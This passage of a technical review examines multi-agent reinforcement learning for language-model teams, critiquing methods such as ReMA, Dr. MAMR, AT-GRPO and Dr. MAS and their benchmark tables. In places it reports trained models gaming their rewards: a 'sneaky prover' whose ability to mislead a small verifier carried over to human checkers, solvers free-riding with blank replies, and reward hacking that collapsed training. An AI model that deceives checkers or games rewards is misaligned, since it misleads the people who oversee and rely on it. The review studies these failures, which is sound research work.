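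| Generators that were right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| Two of three | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| All three | 0.00 | −2.00 |

Pulici and colleagues intend this scheme to teach critics to correct the generators' mistakes, not just to give right answers. But a right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one in every row. The generators finish before the critic writes, so G doesn't depend on what the critic does and acts as another baseline. In a basic policy gradient, the scheme therefore pushes the critic in the same average direction as a plain reward for being right. It can still change the noise in the updates, and it removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

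The measured effect is correspondingly uncertain. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the trained team scored 41.9 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for a team of six untrained copies. When the critics were trained with GRPO's usual advantage instead, the team scored 41.1 percent, and the 0.8-point difference is not statistically significant. Pulici and colleagues also point out that their critics corrected the generators on 19.6 percent of questions, more than any other model they tested, but the untrained copies did so on 18.5 percent. None of the other models was trained as a critic, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the special advantage.

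Training separate roles may not have been necessary either. Pulici and colleagues also trained one model alone, using the method and data of an earlier model called STILL-3 and a similar set of added weights. Six copies of this model, acting as generators and critics, scored 41.3 percent, which is not significantly different from MADA-RL's score. The models in MADA-RL together write about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with majority voting using the same number of tokens.

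### Does a critic help other partners?

A critic that has learned which feedback one generator can use might be less useful to another. Xie and colleagues tested the CTRL critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it trained with. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed after one revision.

| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 32.32 |
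| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 |
| CTRL | 23.03 | 33.39 |

CTRL training made the critic more useful to GPT-4o on CodeContests but less useful on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. When paired with the generator used in its training, the trained critic did better than the untrained one on both benchmarks, so some of what it learned may help only that generator. Xie and colleagues describe the critic as generalizing well, which fits the CodeContests results better than the LiveCodeBench results.

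The Critique-RL critic's judgments transferred better than its advice. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, the critic judged 51 percent of answers correctly on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, about twice as many as a critic that had only been fine-tuned. It raised the generator's final accuracy from 21.6 to 30.4 percent, but the fine-tuned critic raised it almost as much, to 29.8. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the Critique-RL critic raised accuracy on the same questions by only 2.1 points, although the fine-tuned critic barely changed it.

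Kim and colleagues tested partner matching directly. They trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each for a different generator, and used all three to train Qwen3-8B.

| Generator the critic trained with | Gain for Qwen3-8B on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 |

The matched critic helped most, and Kim and colleagues conclude that critics remain useful to generators they weren't trained with. That conclusion is doubtful because the comparison doesn't include an untrained critic of the same size. The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic produced a gain of 3.08 points, more than either mismatched critic. Training a critic with a different generator may have helped only a little, or not at all.

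Kirchner and colleagues tested prover-verifier training with new partners by asking people to judge the provers' solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although it had learned to write them for a small model. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so its ability to mislead the small model also transferred to people.

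## A planner and a solver: how one model stops contributing

Under a group reward, a model can do nothing useful and still score as well as its partner. Zhang's survey lists this free-riding as one of five recurring failures in training language-model teams. In one detailed case, a planner was supposed to guide a solver, but after joint training the planner did most of the work and the solver often returned a blank reply.

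### When a quiet role has collapsed

Role collapse means that a role stops doing distinct work that affects the result. A role that does little has not necessarily collapsed. In a sensible division of labour, a planner may write a careful plan for a hard problem and leave an easy one to the solver. A role can also be unnecessary from the start, like the reader in Chen and colleagues' chain of ten agents, whose message hardly affected the reward. A role has collapsed if the team would do better with that role doing its job. Otherwise, a developer can remove it.

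A program can also withhold one model's output by design. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic scores each plan from 0 to 1, and the solver receives the plan only if it scores at least 0.3. The planner's reward depends on the plan's score and format, so training still rewards better plans even when the solver never receives them.

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, let a planner choose whether to break each problem into parts, rewrite it more simply or leave the plan empty. With two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the planner learned to adapt its choice to the difficulty of the problem. With two 1-billion-parameter models, the planner soon left every plan empty. Wan and colleagues think it did so to avoid penalties for bad formatting. This would be role collapse if the planner's plans could have helped, but such a small model may not have been able to write useful plans.

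### ReMA: separating planning from solving

A single reasoning model has to learn to plan, monitor its progress and carry out the detailed steps all at once. ReMA gives planning and monitoring to one role, the planner, and the detailed steps to another, the solver. In the simpler version, the planner writes one plan and the solver follows it. Both start as copies of the same model but have separate policies. Training updates one while the other stays frozen, then switches.

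Both rewards depend on the solver's answers. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer without it. The planner's reward is the fraction of the solver's sampled answers that are right. To keep the planner from doing the solver's job, its prompt forbids it to answer the question, and it loses 1 if it writes a formatted answer.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven sets of mathematics problems.

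| Model | Untrained | One model, trained alone | One model, trained to plan and then solve | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.05 | 25.45 | 25.58 | 26.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.89 | 33.32 | 35.55 | 36.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.24 | 50.48 | 50.84 | 53.09 |

ReMA has the best average for each model, but the gains depend heavily on two small tests, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40. On each test, the trained Qwen pair solved four more problems than the untrained model. These eight problems account for Qwen's entire average gain, since its accuracy on the other five tests fell by an average of 0.7 points.

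Wan and colleagues also trained models to judge which of two responses to a request was better. The team of Llama-3.1 models gained 7.9 points over the untrained model, slightly more than either single model trained on the task. The team of Qwen models gained 1.8 points, less than the 2.7 and 4.0 points that the single models gained. The largest gain the paper highlights, 8.5 points, comes from a version of the test in which the same request could appear in both training and test data.

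In the longer version of ReMA, the planner and solver share a policy and take turns. The planner writes a marker to signal that the problem is finished, and the solver then gives the final answer. Wan and colleagues began with a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on 800 example conversations, then trained it with a form of GRPO. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70 percent, and average accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 5 percent.

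These results were very sensitive to the limits on the number of turns and the length of each reply. Under some limits, the model filled a turn with repeated text or started giving empty replies after a few turns.

### Blank replies and fading influence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that in the longer version the solver often left its replies blank or merely copied or summarized the planner. They had expected taking turns to discourage this, because a poor reply also harms the steps that follow.

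In one example, the team has to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver returned a blank response. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the solver repeated 2,520. The right answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A solver that checked the letters could have corrected the mistake.

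A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To measure a step's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to every token of that step and compared the model's probabilities for the next step with and without the block. A large difference means that the next step depends strongly on the blocked one.

This measure doesn't distinguish a useful correction from a persuasive mistake, and it can miss the value of a check that finds nothing wrong. If the solver copies the planner, hiding the copy may change little because the original is still visible, but hiding the planner's text before the solver copies it changes a great deal. Copying therefore tends to make the planner look influential and the solver look passive, which is correct if the copy adds nothing.

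Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the solver's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that told the solver never to give a blank or trivial reply and the planner not to calculate the final answer. These prompts narrowed the gap but did not restore the solver's influence to its original level.

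The next table gives the corresponding scores on MATH500. Dr. MAMR is Zhang and colleagues' full remedy.

| Team | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| ReMA | 74.4% |
| ReMA with prompts against laziness | 75.6% |
| Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 percent amounts to three of the 500 problems, and the prompts' gain over ReMA amounts to six problems. With a standard error of about 1.9 points for each score, neither change is good evidence of an effect. Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA is more substantial, at 20 problems.

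The first two scores may not come from the longer version of ReMA. They exactly match Wan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B in the simpler version. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, all seven of the untrained model's scores and four of ReMA's seven also match Wan and colleagues' table, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused at least some of the results. In the earlier experiment, the untrained score came from one model answering alone, and each ReMA role wrote only once. If the scores were reused, the three-problem drop is not evidence of a solver becoming lazy over several turns. The influence measurements are better evidence of laziness.

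### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

ReMA gives every turn in a run the same advantage, then divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns. This keeps long runs from dominating training. With an advantage of +1, each turn has a weight of 0.5 in a two-turn run but 0.2 in a five-turn run, so each turn in the shorter run receives 2.5 times as much reinforcement.

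Zhang and colleagues attribute the lazy solver to this division. They argue that it makes training favour replies that lead to fewer turns, and that runs with a lazy solver tend to be shorter. They prove that when two runs share a beginning and earn the same reward, the shorter run contributes a larger gradient at a given turn, unless the longer run's gradient before the division is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of its number of turns to the shorter run's.

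But the theorem concerns only the size of the gradient, and a larger gradient can also discourage a reply more strongly. If both runs fail with an advantage of −1, each turn has a weight of −0.5 in the short run and −0.2 in the long one. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalizes the shorter run less, but their formula implies the opposite. They describe the same effect correctly when discussing earlier research on answer length, where a similar division favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

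The net effect depends on the mix of successes and failures. Suppose half of all runs on a problem succeed, so GRPO gives successes an advantage of +1 and failures −1. The table shows what happens after different openings by the planner, assuming that short and long runs with the same opening succeed equally often.

| Success rate after the opening | Average advantage | Average weight per turn, two turns | Average weight per turn, five turns |
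|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The division favours short runs after a better-than-average opening and long runs after a worse-than-average one. After an average opening, the successes and failures cancel out.

The division could still contribute to laziness. If the planner's opening already contains a correct solution, ending the conversation early is reinforced more per turn than checking the solution at length. The solver may learn from these cases to contribute little. But when the planner makes a mistake, as in the ELLIPSE example, the division increases the penalty for ending early.

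Zhang and colleagues found that runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. This fits their explanation, but a planner that solves the whole problem in its first turn would also shorten the conversation and leave the solver with little to do. A blank reply still counts as a turn, so the division gives it an advantage over a useful reply only if the blank reply makes the run end sooner.

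### Other possible causes

ReMA also divides each turn's contribution by the number of tokens in it, which may encourage blank replies more directly. A blank reply is only an end marker, so that token receives the turn's full weight, while each token of a 200-token reply receives 1/200 of it. A successful run therefore reinforces stopping at once much more than starting a useful reply, although a failed run discourages stopping just as strongly.

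Zhang and colleagues consider dividing by turns a more serious problem than dividing by tokens, because a run has far fewer turns than tokens. But the strength of either bias depends on the ratio between the alternatives, which is 2.5 for the runs above and 200 for the replies. Their remedy still divides by tokens.

The longer version of ReMA also does less to make the planner leave work for the solver. The simpler version forbids the planner to answer and penalizes it for doing so, but the longer one, as Wan and colleagues describe it, does neither. Its prompt even tells the planner to confirm the final answer. Since the planner and solver run on the same weights, the planner can do the calculations just as well. The prompts against laziness brought back an instruction not to calculate the answer, but they also changed the solver's instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment which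 change mattered.

A penalty for stating the answer might not be enough by itself. In a variant of the simpler version, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the solver's sampled answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were right. The planner began to write out full solutions, often including the answer, despite a penalty for formatted answers. The solver began to check these solutions, and one typical checking phrase appeared 30 times as often as under the usual reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal. Unlike the silent solver, this one may still have contributed, but they did not measure how often its checks corrected a mistake.

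Once the planner does most of the work, the group reward may make it hard for the solver to recover. Pernot and Retault, in *Drowning in Routine*, show that turns that don't affect the reward add noise to the update but, on average, no useful signal. The signal-to-noise advantage of crediting each turn separately, rather than giving the whole run one score, grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that affect the reward. If only a quarter of the turns matter, separate credit doubles the ratio. This result depends on several assumptions, including a good enough estimate of each turn's value. It may explain why a passive solver doesn't learn to contribute, but it doesn't explain why the solver became passive.

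The shared policy may also play a part, as may the shared baseline, which Dr. MAS replaces with a separate one for each role.

### Dr. MAMR's three changes

Dr. MAMR removes the division by the number of turns. It also credits each step for its influence and rewards the solver for useful restarts.

Blocking or removing a step in a single run gives a noisy estimate of its influence, because the result depends on the exact wording and on what came next. Dr. MAMR therefore groups similar steps from different runs, using a small language model to compare their meanings. It estimates how much each step in the group changes the probability of the text that follows, then averages the results. This is loosely based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a player's contribution over all the teams the player could join. Averaging over similar steps avoids having to sample many new continuations.

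The published formula for influence seems to have the wrong sign. It takes the log-probability of the next step with the earlier step hidden and subtracts the log-probability with it visible. If the log-probability is −50 with the earlier step hidden and −20 with it visible, the influence is −30, whereas a blank reply that changes nothing scores 0. Dr. MAMR rescales this score and adds it to the advantage, so the formula as written would give the blank reply more credit than the influential one. Zhang and colleagues report that influence grew during training, so their code may use the opposite sign.

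Both roles became more influential with Dr. MAMR, but the method directly rewards influence, so the increase doesn't show that the solver's work became more useful.

When the solver does participate, it may keep relying on an early mistake in a long conversation, even after the planner has given it better instructions. The restart reward addresses this problem. In a trial without further training, Zhang and colleagues prompted the solver to start again when new instructions contradicted its reasoning. This raised accuracy by about 8 percent on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems.

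Dr. MAMR trains this behaviour with a restart marker. After a restart, a program hides the solver's earlier replies and checks whether the solver's final answer becomes more probable. The restart earns +1 if hiding the replies makes a right answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

The published example of a restart isn't very convincing. The solver had already found the four correct intersection points of two parabolas and a circle. After restarting, it listed the same four points, and the planner calculated the area between them. Zhang and colleagues say the restart rescued the solution, but it didn't correct any error in the conversation.

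### Results and ablations

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on the four tests that Zhang and colleagues used to check each part of Dr. MAMR.

| Training | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, GRPO | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Dr. MAMR, keeping the division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
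| Dr. MAMR, without influence credit | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Dr. MAMR, without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

All three changes appear to help, and leaving out the influence credit lowers accuracy the most. The differences are only one or two problems on AIME24 and two to four on AMC23, but the versions rank in the same order on OlympiadBench. The version that keeps the division by turns still does better than ReMA on three of the four tests, so the division can't explain all of ReMA's poor performance. These comparisons measure accuracy, not how often the solver leaves a reply blank, so they don't show which change makes it contribute again.

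On average across the seven mathematics tests, ReMA did worse than a single model trained with GRPO, while Dr. MAMR did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.0 percent for ReMA, 55.1 for the single model and 58.4 for Dr. MAMR. Dr. MAMR's lead over the single model was 2.4 points with 3 billion parameters and 4.4 points with 14 billion.

Some of this lead may come from extra fine-tuning. Because the original models rarely restarted, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Dr. MAMR on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by restarts. They say the other models in the main comparison started reinforcement learning without this stage. It would be fairer to compare Dr. MAMR with a single model or a ReMA team fine-tuned on similar examples.

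They also tried to assign credit more precisely in ReMA by using a separate model to score each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But their formula adds the score to the ratio between a turn's new and old probabilities, rather than to the turn's advantage. Adding it to the ratio affects when clipping applies but doesn't directly reward a good turn. If they implemented the formula as printed, the collapse is only weak evidence against rewarding individual turns.

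ReMA's training was also unstable without this change. The 7-billion-parameter team's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter team collapsed after only 20, even on the easier MATH problems. Dr. MAMR remained stable in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preventing laziness stabilizes training, but instability could also cause laziness, since Wan and colleagues had already observed empty replies as a symptom of unstable settings.

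## Keeping training stable when roles differ: AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS

The way GRPO compares outputs can also make training unstable. When one model answers a question eight times, all eight answers share a prompt, so their scores are comparable. In a team, a role's prompt also contains what the other roles have written, and some roles act more often than others. AT-GRPO therefore compares only outputs that have the same prompt. Dr. MAS keeps the usual rollouts but gives each role its own baseline. Neither method fully solves credit assignment, which a third method, CCPO, aims to do.

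### Outputs with different prompts

Suppose a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test for it. If the program's output doesn't match the test, both agents see the mismatch and revise their work. In one rollout, the coder's first program contains a small mistake, while in another, the coder misunderstands the problem. The small mistake is easier to fix, so that revision will probably score higher even if the coder revises both programs equally well.

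Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, blame such comparisons for the poor results of ordinary GRPO in teams. (The version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations is titled *STRONGER TOGETHER*.) They call the effect a bias, but the mismatch mostly adds noise, since a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update.

Comparing only outputs with identical prompts would remove this noise, but ordinary rollouts produce too few outputs that share a prompt. If a team attempts a problem four times from the start, the coder's prompts will usually differ from the second turn on. Each revision would then be alone in its group and get an advantage of 0.

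### Four candidates at every turn

AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO) creates the missing comparisons by branching. At each turn, an agent writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt. A program scores them immediately, and the four scores form one GRPO group. The highest-scoring candidate becomes part of the conversation, and the next agent then writes four candidates. An episode lasts up to four turns.

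Each score is the sum of a team reward and a local reward for the role. In coding, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward gives 0.1 if the program compiles, 0.1 if it runs without crashing, and up to 0.8 for passing the tests. A program that compiles, runs and passes half the tests scores 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1.1. The tester's local reward depends largely on whether a known correct program passes its test. The tester's four candidates all concern the same program, so they presumably get the same team reward, which cancels out. In that case, the tester learns only from its local reward.

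To credit messages, Chen and colleagues run the workflow to the end from each candidate. AT-GRPO doesn't do this, which saves computation but can reward a step that looks good and doesn't improve the final result. Zhao and colleagues prove that always choosing the highest-scoring output is optimal, but they assume that a higher immediate score never means worse long-term prospects.

Sokoban, one of the test games, can violate this assumption. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The team reward counts the boxes on targets, so pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a reward even if it blocks another box. A local reward for avoiding the simplest dead ends reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

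### Results for two-agent teams

Each team has two Qwen3 models with either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters. In the games and in Plan-Path, where the task is to find a route through a 10 × 10 grid, one agent writes Python code and the other checks its output and chooses the moves. In mathematics, one agent reasons in words while the other writes code, and they revise their answers until they agree.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter models.

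| Test | One model, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared policy | AT-GRPO, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (6 × 6) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
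| AIME24 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

The paper's headline claim is that AT-GRPO raises accuracy on long planning tasks from between 14 and 47 percent to between 96 and 99.5 percent. The higher range includes the 99.5 percent result on Sudoku, but the lower range omits the single model's 54 percent on the same game. The claim also holds only for the larger models. Teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with AT-GRPO solved at most 11.5 percent of the Sokoban puzzles.

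Teams with separate policies beat the single trained model by an average of 7.6 points on code and 17.9 points on mathematics. The untrained teams already led by 5.1 and 7.8 points, so much of the gain comes from the workflow. Ordinary GRPO made the 8-billion-parameter team worse than the untrained team on all six of these tests, which supports the concern about unfair comparisons. But it made the smaller team slightly worse on only one of the six, so the problem may depend on the model or its training data.

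With the smaller models, separate policies beat a shared policy by an average of 2.4 points on coding, but the shared policy scored higher on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, with 39.6 percent against 35.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that writing programs and writing tests require different skills, whereas both mathematics agents have to reason about the problem. The results for the larger models don't fit this explanation well, since separate policies did better on both AIME tests.

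Zhao and colleagues also trained larger mathematics teams in which a judge combines the other agents' answers. AIME24 accuracy rose from 18.2 to 47.7 percent as the team grew to seven agents, but the seven-agent team still scored below the two-agent teams in the table.

### Why planning improved so much

The main reason is probably that the team could write code. In the planning tests, the single model chooses its moves without running a program, while the team's tool agent can write a standard search algorithm, such as breadth-first search, that finds a route through any grid of this kind. Once the team learns to do this, it can solve nearly every Plan-Path problem. Mathematics problems vary much more. Zhao and colleagues also note that the Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively on code and mathematics, which may have left less to gain.

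Joint training still made a large difference. On Plan-Path, the untrained team of 1.7-billion-parameter models scored 10 percent. Joint training with ordinary GRPO raised the score to 82 percent, and AT-GRPO raised it to 96 or 97 percent. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles separately and then combined them, the team scored 16 percent.

In one Sokoban example, the untrained planner received a correct path for the box but used it as the player's path, so the player ran into a wall. After training, the planner moved the player behind the box and then pushed the box. Neither agent could easily learn this without the other, because the planner has to interpret the tool agent's output correctly.

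The agents also became specialized. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two trained models' roles, accuracy on Plan-Path fell from 96 to 6 percent. But a team with a shared policy also scored 96 percent, so the roles didn't need separate models to reach that accuracy.

AT-GRPO improved most on ordinary GRPO in Sokoban, where it raised the larger team's score from 30 percent to at least 96 percent. It added little for the larger team on Sudoku or Plan-Path. The fairer comparisons may not explain all of the Sokoban improvement, because AT-GRPO also continues each episode from the best of four outputs, which lets the agents practise from more promising positions. Zhao and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

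The planner in Plan-Path earned extra reward for moves along a shortest path, so the local rewards could have revealed part of the solution. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained a team with rewards only for success and correct formatting. Without the local rewards, accuracy was 89 percent instead of 93 on Plan-Path and 93 percent instead of 96 on Sokoban, so most of the improvement didn't depend on such hints.

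The experiments lack a full comparison with a single model that can write and run code. In coding, the team's coder sees what its program does on the tester's test, while the single model sees no test results. Zhao and colleagues let a single model revise its work over several turns without running it, but this lowered the trained 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench from 25.7 to 16.8 percent. On Plan-Path, a small model trained alone as the code agent reached 14.5 percent. This suggests that a coding tool isn't enough by itself, but Zhao and colleagues give few details of the training.

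A comparison with MAPoRL shows how much the tool can matter. MAPoRL's agents all reason in words, whereas one of Zhao and colleagues' agents writes code. Using Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues' team scored 84.4 percent before training, compared with the 81.0 percent they cite for MAPoRL after training. AT-GRPO added another 4.3 points.

### Roles that act unequally often

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different mismatch. It trains a search team in which a verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If it doesn't, a search agent queries a search engine; once it does, an answer agent writes the final answer. The search agent may act three times in one rollout and never in another.

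Ordinary GRPO uses the mean reward μ and standard deviation σ of all the rollouts on a question. The rollouts in which role k acts may have a different mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, counting a rollout once for each time the role acts. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of the role's gradient is then proportional to

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

apart from a correction for any correlation between the rewards and the size of the gradient, which they report is usually small. The expression is the average squared advantage over the role's outputs. It exceeds 1 if the role's rewards vary enough or lie far enough from the overall mean.

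Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, so μ is 0.125 and σ² is about 0.109. The search agent acts once in the correct rollout, once in a wrong one, and not at all in the other six. The rewards in its two rollouts have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, which gives a factor of (0.25 + 0.141) / 0.109, or about 3.6. The typical length of the gradient grows by the square root of this factor, about 1.9.

Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with μ_k and σ_k, which reduces the factor to 1. The table shows the search agent's advantages in this example. The last column gives the accuracy that Feng and colleagues measured for a search team of separate Qwen2.5-7B models with each form of normalization.

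| Baseline | Advantage, correct rollout | Advantage, wrong rollout | Factor | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ and σ (GRPO) | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.6 | 28.0% |
| μ_k and σ | +1.51 | −1.51 | 2.3 | 39.1% |
| μ and σ_k | +1.75 | −0.25 | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| μ_k and σ_k (Dr. MAS) | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.0 | 43.8% |

Measured accuracies rise as the factor in the example falls. Feng and colleagues suggest that the roles' rewards differ more in spread than in mean, which would explain why σ_k helps more than μ_k.

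If a role acts the same number of times in every rollout, the mean and standard deviation of its rewards equal those of the whole group, and Dr. MAS gives it the same advantages as ordinary GRPO. The method therefore has no effect in a fixed workflow where a planner writes one plan and a solver follows it. It can change the advantages when the agents decide who acts next or when to stop.

The group size also limits how much the mismatch can enlarge gradients. Among N rollouts, no reward can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the factor is at most N − 1. Feng and colleagues used five rollouts per question for search, so the factor is at most 4 and the mismatch can at most double the gradient norm. In their worst case, however, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 before training broke down with invalid numbers. The mismatch can't have caused that spike directly,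 although repeated oversized updates might have led to it.

### What Dr. MAS improved

Besides the search team, Feng and colleagues trained a mathematics team in which a solver writes a solution and a verifier accepts it or asks for a revision. The table gives avg@16, the average accuracy in percent over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Task and model | One model, GRPO | Shared policy, GRPO | Shared policy, Dr. MAS | Separate policies, GRPO | Separate policies, Dr. MAS |
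|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report relative gains over GRPO of 5.6 percent on mathematics and 15.2 percent on search. The team's average rose by 3.2 percentage points on mathematics, from 57.6 to 60.8, and by 5.3 points on search, from 34.7 to 40.0.

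Most of Dr. MAS's gain on search comes from the one team that scored 28.0 percent with GRPO. That team's roles collapsed: the search agent's gradients grew out of control, and the team then stopped searching. In the other three search comparisons, Dr. MAS gained an average of 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues tested the forms of normalization on the collapsed team, so those results mainly show that any of the changes reduces the damage. The 0.9-point difference between the two best versions could be due to chance.

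Dr. MAS teams also did better than a single trained model in every comparison, but by only 0.4 points with the larger search models and a shared policy. The teams can write more text per problem, which may explain part of their lead. The comparison of 36 trained workflows, discussed later, is more controlled.

Separate policies also let the roles use models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter search and answer agents with 3-billion-parameter Llama models and kept the larger verifier. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the estimated cost of running the team fell by 41.8 percent.

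### Comparing the two methods

Feng and colleagues compare their Qwen3-8B mathematics teams with the published results for AT-GRPO. The figures are percentages of right answers.

| Policies | Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | AT-GRPO | 50.0 | 35.2 | 56.8 |
| Shared | Dr. MAS | 54.8 | 39.4 | 59.3 |
| Separate | AT-GRPO | 57.0 | 40.0 | 56.6 |
| Separate | Dr. MAS | 44.6 | 41.5 | 59.0 |

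Dr. MAS has the higher score in five of the six comparisons, but this doesn't show that it is the better training method. A single Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO scored 36.0 percent on AIME24 in Feng and colleagues' experiment and 18.3 percent in Zhao and colleagues', so the experiments evidently differed in ways unrelated to the teams. The teams also differed, since one AT-GRPO agent could use Python. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly like for like.

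AT-GRPO also removes the mismatch that Dr. MAS corrects, because it computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each set of four candidates. But it needs a score for every candidate as soon as the agent has written it. A search query has no obvious immediate score, because its usefulness may not be clear until the team answers the question. Dr. MAS needs only the final result, but it still compares outputs that respond to different prompts.

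### Better scaling without better credit

In the four episodes about the remainder of 7^100, Dr. MAS would still reinforce the false critique that the generator ignored. The critic acted once in each episode, so normalization would leave its advantages unchanged. Feng and colleagues recognize that credit assignment remains a source of instability.

AT-GRPO's local rewards provide some of the missing credit. For example, a tester can earn a good score for a correct test even if the program is bad. But local rewards require defining good work for each role in advance, a difficulty that a group reward avoids.

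### What would have happened without the role?

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result it would have had without one of its members. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a thinker that writes out reasoning and a solver that reads it and answers. The method, CCPO, also has the solver answer the question without the thinker's message. The thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward for this solo answer.

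| Team's answer | Solver's solo answer | Group reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

Li and colleagues' tests of different pairs of models show why such credit is needed. In some pairs, the thinker made the solver less accurate than it was alone.

But CCPO's formula may not give the thinker better information than GRPO does. The solo answer doesn't depend on the thinker's message, so its reward acts as a baseline, like the draft's score in Critique-RL. GRPO already subtracts a baseline, and the solo answer adds noise because the solver writes a new one for each rollout. If the team and the solver alone are each right half the time, subtracting the solo reward doubles the variance from 0.25 to 0.5. Averaging many solo answers would avoid this noise, but the average would be the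 same for every rollout in a group, so GRPO would cancel it out.

Li and colleagues prove that counterfactual credit can reduce noise, but only compared with an update that subtracts no baseline. CCPO also rescales the credit using its history over earlier batches, which could change how much the thinker learns from different questions.

The method makes more sense for voting, where a program removes one agent's answer and recounts the remaining votes. The other answers stay the same, so the subtraction removes some of the luck of having good or bad partners. If four of five agents are right, the majority would be right without any one of them, so each earns a credit of 0. That is correct in that no single vote was necessary, but the team would fail if all four stopped trying.

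The solver in CCPO gets a mixture of the team's reward and its own solo reward. The more the thinker has helped in the past, the more the team's reward counts. If the thinker has made no difference on average, the two rewards count equally. This weighting should discourage the solver from depending on a poor thinker, but the weights on the two rewards change slowly.

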